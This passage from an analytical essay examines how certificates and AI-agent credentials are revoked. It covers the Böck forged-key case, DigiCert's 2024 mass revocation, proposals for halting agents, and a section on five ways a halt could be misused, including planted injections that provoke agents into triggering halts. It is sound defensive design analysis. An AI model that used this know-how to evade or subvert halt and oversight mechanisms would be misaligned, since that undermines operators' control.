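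The certificates used RSA, in which the public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. The private key contains the same number and the two primes. To use small numbers as an example, if the public number is 3,233, the real private key contains the primes 53 and 61. A forger can copy 3,233 from the certificate, which anyone can download, and add two other primes, such as 47 and 71. The forged key doesn't work because these multiply to 3,337, but someone who checks only that the certificate and the key both contain 3,233 will find a match.

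Böck posted the forged keys on Pastebin, a public site for sharing text, and hid them in his reports among real leaked keys he had found there. Comodo noticed something was wrong. Symantec revoked every certificate in the report, including the one for Böck's test domain. He concluded that Symantec would very likely have revoked the certificate for a stranger's website too, taking that site offline.

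When he wrote to Symantec as the domain's owner, the company's support staff told him that a "log check" had shown that the key was compromised. They didn't mention Pastebin, and he had already told the company, under his real name, that the key was faulty. A real victim would have had trouble rebutting evidence that Symantec never described. In a statement that Lifehacker quotes, Symantec admitted a gap in how it matched public and private keys and said it had corrected the procedure.

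Symantec could have caught the forgery by multiplying the two primes. A signed challenge is a better test because it doesn't require anyone to hand over the key. The authority picks a random message, the reporter signs it with the private key, and the authority checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. The message has to be new each time, or the reporter could reuse a signature the real owner had made earlier. A reader of Böck's post pointed out that ACME, a system for issuing certificates automatically, already supported revocation requests signed with the certificate's private key.

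A valid signature from a certificate's private key justifies revoking the certificate, no matter who sent it. Either the reporter is the owner, who may revoke the certificate at will, or somebody else has the key. Base rates hardly matter, because the chance of producing a valid signature without the key is negligible. One anonymous report with such a signature is also stronger evidence than a thousand reports without one.

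Under Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons*, the scope of a revocation depends on whether the requester proves possession of the key. If they do, the authority must revoke every certificate that uses the key, including those of other customers. If a certificate owner says the key is compromised but can't prove possession, the authority may revoke that owner's certificates but can't treat the claim as evidence for revoking anyone else's.

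### DigiCert's mass revocation

Even a well-founded revocation can do a lot of damage. In July 2024, DigiCert announced that it had not properly checked who controlled some of its customers' domains (DigiCert, 2024). In one of its methods, the customer adds a random code to the domain's records, and DigiCert had sometimes left out an underscore at the start of the code. Although the error had nothing to do with stolen keys, the 24-hour deadline for revocation still applied to the 83,267 affected certificates.

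Alegeus, a company that manages healthcare accounts, went to court. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), it argued that revocation would cut people off from their accounts, that DigiCert had caused the problem, and that a week's delay would do little harm. The court granted a temporary restraining order less than four hours before the deadline. The presentation objects that the court had not received all the contract documents and that customers have to accept a certificate authority's right to revoke immediately.

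The order covered only the certificates issued to Alegeus, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). But DigiCert gave all its affected customers up to five days because, it said, some ran critical infrastructure and couldn't replace their certificates sooner without interrupting services. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) of temporary disruption to websites and applications.

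*DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's incident report, reports that many customers missed the notice and some thought the email was phishing. Most didn't use automation to replace their certificates. DigiCert tried to identify customers with exceptional circumstances, but so many claimed them that its staff couldn't keep up. A day later, DigiCert postponed revocation to the final deadline for everyone who hadn't finished replacing their certificates.

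A commenter on the report argued that DigiCert should have revoked all the affected certificates without warning, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. The CA/Browser Forum presentation also describes the lawsuit as a threat, because customers could routinely use courts to avoid revocation. That would be dangerous if a thief had the key, but a missing underscore is much weaker evidence that the wrong person holds a particular certificate. The delay was therefore probably less harmful than cutting off people's healthcare accounts.

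Certificate authorities now have to keep a mass revocation plan and test it every year, a requirement that Wilson (2025) put to a vote in *VOTING PERIOD*. In April 2026, SSL.com had to revoke certificates over a fault in how it validated domains, although it said there was no security issue. Its automated system had issued all of them, and customers could get replacements immediately, according to *Compliance Update* (2026). Fast replacement makes an unnecessary revocation much less disruptive.

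### Proposals for halting AI agents

An agent's credentials might include a certificate, an access token for a service, or an entry in a registry of agents. Most plans for revoking them are still proposals.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has one. A service could then stop one misbehaving instance without blocking everyone who uses the same model.

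*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes revocable certificates that describe an agent, for example by listing the tools it can use. It also proposes an incident-reporting system, open to people and other agents, with a filter for spurious reports. Services could give agents a separate entrance, which the paper calls an agent channel. If malicious text started spreading from agent to agent, a service could close that channel while people kept using the site. The paper leaves open when to revoke a certificate and what recourse to offer if one contains a mistake.

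A company that supplies an agent's model can also shut the agent down by closing the customer's account, as Anthropic does when it bans a user. That doesn't work if the agent runs on its owner's computer with an openly available model. Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor such agents, so reports from those who deal with them could help make up for the lack of monitoring.

Registries would give agents something like domain names. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry in which an agent's certificate can be invalidated, for instance after a key compromise, and its entry removed or flagged. The domain registrar GoDaddy already offers a command for this, *Revoke an active agent or cancel a pending registration*, which requires an access token with the right permission. The caller must choose a reason from a list but doesn't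 have to submit evidence. This suits owners retiring their own agents, but a thief with the token could use the command too. One of the reasons in GoDaddy's *Revocation* is "certificate hold", which sounds temporary, but the possible statuses include "revoked" and don't include one for an agent on hold.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft specification (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), sets stricter rules for outsiders' reports. Independent monitors compare an agent's public records with a tamper-evident log and publish signed findings, but they can't halt anything. The registration authority, which runs the registry, must not act on one monitor's report alone and must check the finding itself. If the finding is correct, the authority tells search services to hide the agent, a step it can reverse, before it considers permanent revocation.

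These precautions guard well against false reports about an agent's records, but the monitors don't check its behavior. An agent with perfect records could be emptying a customer's bank account. Hiding an agent also leaves its certificate valid, so it could keep working for anyone who had already found it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the power to halt an agent to the person or company it acts for. Withdrawing the agent's authority would invalidate its credentials and those of any sub-agents it had created. Under *Delegation Rights* (2026), a platform could suspend a visiting agent for documented violations, such as abnormal load or unauthorized access to data, but the response would have to be proportionate.

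| Proposal | Who can halt the agent | On what evidence | What stops | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent channels, Chan and colleagues | The service | An incident, such as a spreading malicious text | All agents using the channel | Reopen the channel |
| Hiding an agent, Courtney and colleagues | The registration authority | A mismatch in records, reported by more than one monitor and checked | New users finding the agent | Lift the measure |
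| Revocation, GoDaddy | Anyone with an authorized token | A reason from a list | The agent's certificate | Probably a new registration |
| Legal kill switch, *Law at the Speed of AI* | The person or company the agent acts for | Probably none needed | The agent and its sub-agents | Probably new credentials |
| Suspension, *Delegation Rights* | The platform | Documented violations | Access to that platform | Correct the problem, appeal or recertify |

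Researchers also disagree about how permanent a halt should be. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that an organization delete an agent's core identity after an event such as a security alert, because a revoked identity may keep connections that an attacker could use later. That is a good reason to delete the identity after a confirmed break-in, but many alerts are false. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates suspended agents from retired ones and preserves their records, which gives the organization time to find out what happened.

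*OpenAgenet* (2026) distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one. Every change of status should come from an authorized party and include a time and a reason, which an owner would need to contest a halt. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would publish revocations in a shared log so that regulators, insurers and operators all see the same status. A mistaken revocation would also reach all of them, so the correction should spread just as quickly.

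### Five ways to misuse a halt

Each of the following methods has a precedent involving accounts, certificates or AI filters. Their use against agents' credentials is mostly inferred, because agent registries are so new.

An attacker could forge evidence, as Böck did with his keys and the Tanzanian campaign did with backdated websites. The obvious forgery against an agent is a fake transcript in which the agent threatens someone or offers stolen data for sale. If agents signed their messages, a reporter could prove that a message came from the holder of the agent's key. A signed message can still mislead if the attacker leaves out the earlier messages that explain it.

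The clearest precedents for floods of reports are the mass reporting campaigns in Pakistan, Vietnam and China. Chan and colleagues warn that agents will get better at writing convincing false reports, and suggest that linking reports to real identities could help. Giving more weight to reporters with a good record could also help, but a flood that convinces no one can still succeed by exhausting the reviewers, as DigiCert's customers did unintentionally. The draft by Courtney and colleagues requires more than one monitor, but one person could run several, so the authority's own check is the more important protection.

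Impersonation has also worked against accounts. Attackers in Vietnam copied profiles, and hackers took over JuneteenthNY's real accounts. Someone who copies only an agent's name can't sign messages with its key, so services that check signatures should be able to tell the impostor from the agent. If the attacker has stolen the key, it should be revoked immediately, but the owner should be able to get a new one and keep the agent's registration.

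The draft by Courtney and colleagues requires the registration authority to revoke an agent's registration when a new operator registers an agent on the same domain. This makes sense after a domain is sold, but someone who briefly hijacked the domain might be able to get the real owner's agent revoked permanently.

An attacker can also provoke an agent into doing something that triggers a halt. In the filter experiments, planted text made AI systems refuse harmless requests, and a Wikipedia editor stopped a real agent with a test string. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists detected injections (hidden instructions in material the agent reads) as one possible reason for revocation. If detection alone were enough, an attacker could halt an agent by planting instructions, even if the agent correctly ignored them. The paper also lists abnormal patterns of requests, which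 a web page could cause by making an agent keep retrying. Legitimate tasks can look abnormal too, as the No Kings suspension showed.

Attacking a shared credential could do the most damage. Google's accidental suspension of Railway shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 agents contain the same private key. An attacker could extract it from the least protected agent and report the leak. Under a rule like Mozilla's, the authority would have to revoke the credentials of all 1,000. Checking the report more carefully wouldn't help, because the report would be true. Giving each agent its own key would limit the damage to one agent.

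### When a task depends on 50 agents

Small error rates add up when many agents work together. Suppose a task needs 50 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of being wrongly halted, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 keep running on a given day is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, so the task is interrupted on about 4.9% of days, or 18 days a year. To keep interruptions to 1% of days, each agent's daily chance of being wrongly halted would have to fall to about 1 in 5,000.

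A single spare that could replace any of the 50 agents would reduce interruptions to about 0.12% of days, because an interruption would then require two of the 51 agents to be halted on the same day. The spare would need its own credential, because if all 51 shared one, a single halt would stop the spare too.

If 50 agents shared a credential and a false alarm about any of them could trigger its revocation, the daily chance of the task stopping would still be 4.9%, and every interruption would stop all 50. Sharing would lower that chance to 0.1% if the shared credential were no more likely to be revoked than a single agent's own.

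The length of each halt also matters. Eighteen day-long halts a year would stop the task for 18 days, while eighteen ten-minute halts would stop it for three hours.

### Balancing speed against mistakes

An emergency halt has to be possible before an investigation is finished, because an agent can do serious harm in the meantime. An agent that makes a fraudulent payment every ten seconds would make 8,640 of them in the 24 hours that the certificate rules allow. If a malicious text infects one agent and the number of infected agents doubles every ten minutes, four agents will be infected after 20 minutes and 4,096 after two hours.

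Some systems are meant to act much faster than certificate authorities. Courtney and colleagues want revocations to appear in the published status information within five minutes. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that NVIDIA says its monitoring hardware can take just milliseconds to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its permitted area. Such a system monitors the agent directly, so an attacker can't trigger it with a false report but might still be able to trigger it by provoking the agent.

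A short, reversible pause is usually the best response to worrying but inconclusive evidence. A pause that does little harm to an innocent owner requires much weaker evidence than permanent revocation. The service can therefore pause the agent on suspicion and investigate before deciding whether to revoke its credentials.

Pauses, like login lockouts, invite abuse if they are too easy to trigger. If every report led to a ten-minute pause, 144 reports a day could keep an agent offline. As with reported posts, the service should require new evidence before it pauses an agent that it has already cleared. Even one pause can do harm if it interrupts a task, for example after an agent has cancelled a flight but before it has booked another. If it is safe, the service could let the agent finish the current step or hand the task to a person.

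Suspending only some of an agent's permissions reduces the harm further. A service that suspects fraud can block an agent's payments but still let it read messages. This won't be enough if the agent has created sub-agents that take part in the fraud, which is the best argument for revoking a whole chain of credentials at once. But as with domains, the more agents a revocation would stop, the stronger the evidence should be.

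A computer can verify a signed challenge in a fraction of a second, so proof that a key was stolen can justify revoking it immediately and permanently. No comparable test can prove that an agent has behaved harmfully. A signed log can show what the agent did, but someone still has to decide whether the owner authorized those actions.

Credentials that expire quickly make an agent's suspension easier to reverse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* favors a stable identity combined with narrow, short-lived permissions. If permissions last ten minutes, a service can pause an agent by not renewing its permission and end the pause by issuing a new one. The certificate rules already exempt short-lived certificates from mandatory revocation. With such short permissions, however, every agent depends on the issuer, so an attack that took the issuer offline for longer than ten minutes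 would stop them all.

Services can safely wait longer before halting an agent if they can undo what it has done. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, similar to a bank's reversal of a fraudulent payment. They point out that some harm can't be undone, such as an injury caused by a robot, and that easy reversals could lead owners to supervise their agents less carefully.

A pause also needs a rule for what happens if its time limit passes before anyone has reviewed the case. If the agent automatically regains all its permissions, the owner of a harmful agent could flood the reviewers with appeals and wait for the limit to pass. If the pause continues indefinitely, an attacker could use false reports to keep innocent agents offline. The rule can differ by action, so that the agent can read data again but can't make payments or delete anything until a person decides.
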